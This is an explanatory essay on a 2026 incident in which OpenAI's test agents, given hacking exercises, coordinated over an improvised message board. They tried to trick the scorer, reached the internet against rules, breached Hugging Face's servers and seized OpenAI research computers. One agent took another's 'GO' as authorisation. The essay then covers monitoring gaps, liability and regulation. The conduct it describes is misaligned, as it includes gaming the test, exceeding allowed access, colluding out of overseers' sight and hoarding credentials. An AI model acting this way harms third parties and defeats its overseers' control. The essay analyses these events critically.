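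To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a set of 898. Each exercise named a piece of software with a known flaw and told the agent to obtain a secret string of characters using only that flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, though they could install software through an internal service. Many of the exercises had no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate the intended method can't work on 30 to 40 percent of the target programs.

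On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how they had got it. But agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected such a check, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

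Agents tried to find out how the scoring worked from material on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 10 July one of them found working login details left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown security flaws to get into the company's servers. About 700 took part, and they obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research computers there. None of this improved their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

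Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them wrote that it was outside their task. One paused after reasoning that its instructions didn't cover harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in, partly because they tended to help what they called their peers.

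### What is still in dispute

The accounts differ on the agents' aim. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on 21 July, that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more, because many agents had already concluded that their exercise had no solution. OpenAI's full report in August describes both aims.

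Accounts also differ on who caught the agents. OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Sources told Reuters that the company didn't know what had happened until the attack was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's later timeline mostly reconciles the two versions. An alert on its own network led its staff to the agents, but only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out and three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had also seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those observations were.

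The outside investigation was limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

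They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They had far too much text to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other agents, to analyse it. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have made them look better coordinated than they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July METR had asked for investigators of such incidents to have much more access, including being able to run the models and interview staff.

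### Carelessness or an unintended goal

People who think of AI as a tool see this as a badly run test. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the evidence shows an ordinary firm cutting corners, and that OpenAI's apology also advertised its models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, agrees in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says the models have no autonomy or intent, and that OpenAI finds it convenient to suggest otherwise because that makes it look powerful instead of careless.

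OpenAI's findings strongly support them. The company ran the test without the safeguards its customers get. When it later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, it found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, wasn't running on these tests. The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

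The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, saying that no agent went rogue because such systems are meant to get around restrictions and hack into servers. This is only half right, because OpenAI had asked each agent to break into one program by one route, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of the exercise.

Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the agents carried out the attack with no human in the loop, that nobody had intended it and that it did real harm. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explains in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue the goal they are given by any available means unless their makers train them not to.

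OpenAI found signs of this in its training records. During training, the model tried more often to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the test system, and the training process rewarded these attempts. The company also believes that the secret messages grew out of training agents to work in teams. The behaviour therefore came from OpenAI's design decisions, as Rehak would expect, although nobody there had chosen it.

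The agents also behaved differently from a badly secured tool. In early July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the internal software service, OpenAI closed one of the routes they had been exploiting and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased an earlier message board. Within about a day of the tests restarting, new agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They changed their methods when the old ones stopped working, which meets the test for agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

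Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise or crash their own session, because the results would help other agents. This is hard to reconcile with the drive to survive that machines have in films. But OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their exercises to collect passwords and access that the group might find useful. This is a small example of the pursuit of resources predicted by people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

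Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them, which seems right. The agents attacked because of how they were trained, and nobody stopped them because of carelessness. Better safeguards would probably have prevented this attack, but OpenAI can't be the only company with the problem, because Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

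### Who pays when an agent does harm

Khlaaf and Rehak fear that talk of agents lets companies escape responsibility, but it probably wouldn't do so in court. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, data-protection lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that "AI did it" is not a legal excuse, and that a company is fully liable for the tool it runs even if another firm made the model.

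In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after the chatbot on its website gave a grieving customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

An AI system can behave as an agent and still be a product in law, much as a guard dog acts on its own initiative but is legally its owner's property. Software doesn't qualify as a legal agent under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, because that definition describes two persons who both consent to the arrangement. The practical question is which rule a victim can use to get compensation from a company.

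| Legal route | What the victim has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Whoever was careless |
| Product liability | The product was defective | Usually the maker |
| An employer's liability for its staff, extended to AI | The agent did the harm in the course of its work | The company it worked for, however careful it was |

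Negligence and product liability law treat AI as a tool. Some legal scholars have proposed extending a third rule to AI, vicarious liability, which courts use to hold employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit at work. It would be the hardest on companies, because they couldn't escape liability by showing that they had been careful. Calling a system an agent could therefore make its owner pay more often, whereas Khlaaf and Rehak fear that it helps companies avoid responsibility. Their worry is better founded when it comes to public opinion, since a story about rogue machines is more exciting than one about a person who didn't turn on the monitoring.

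Hugging Face would probably have to rely on negligence if it sued. *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, a lawyer's article in In Business Phoenix, places responsibility first on those who design, authorise, deploy and supervise a technology. OpenAI did all four. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack, but the next company that leaves hacking agents unmonitored will find that argument much harder to make.

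Product liability fits this case badly because OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, but they compensate individuals, not companies.

Criminal law fits worst, because the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed mainly at people who break into computers on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI chose to do so. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lawsuit is unlikely, according to The Next Web.

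Blame is harder to assign when one company makes the model and another runs the agent. If the bookshop's agent published its customers' addresses while fixing the payment fault, the customers would sue the shop. The shop might then try to recover the money from the model's maker, but Kolochenko warns that the disclaimers in contracts between such companies usually hold up. The shop would bear the cost even though it had the least chance of finding out beforehand how the model behaves.

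### What a rule should cover

Regulating what people use AI for, as Andrew Ng proposed, makes sense if AI is a tool. But the attack on Hugging Face happened before anyone had used the unreleased model in a product. Fortune (2026) pointed out that no policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even the government, about the attack. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to what companies do with models internally.

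The attack also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI systems to be shown reliable before anyone trusts them with much, because the damage happened during testing. In their favour, OpenAI then deactivated the model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas the problem in July was that a company had disabled its own safeguards. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test, security standards for those tests, and clear liability to outsiders.

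A kill switch would have done little to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. A kill switch is more useful alongside good monitoring. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Klonick's measures don't require lawmakers to decide whether a model has intentions. But they apply before anyone has put a model to a particular use, so they go further than Ng's rules for finished products.

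Regulators could also limit what an agent can access. Stein's study included a trial with British financial authorities that tracked new tools for moving money. A regulator could let an agent compare bank accounts freely but require a person to approve every transfer above a certain sum. This would protect people only if the person approving transfers had enough time to read each request.
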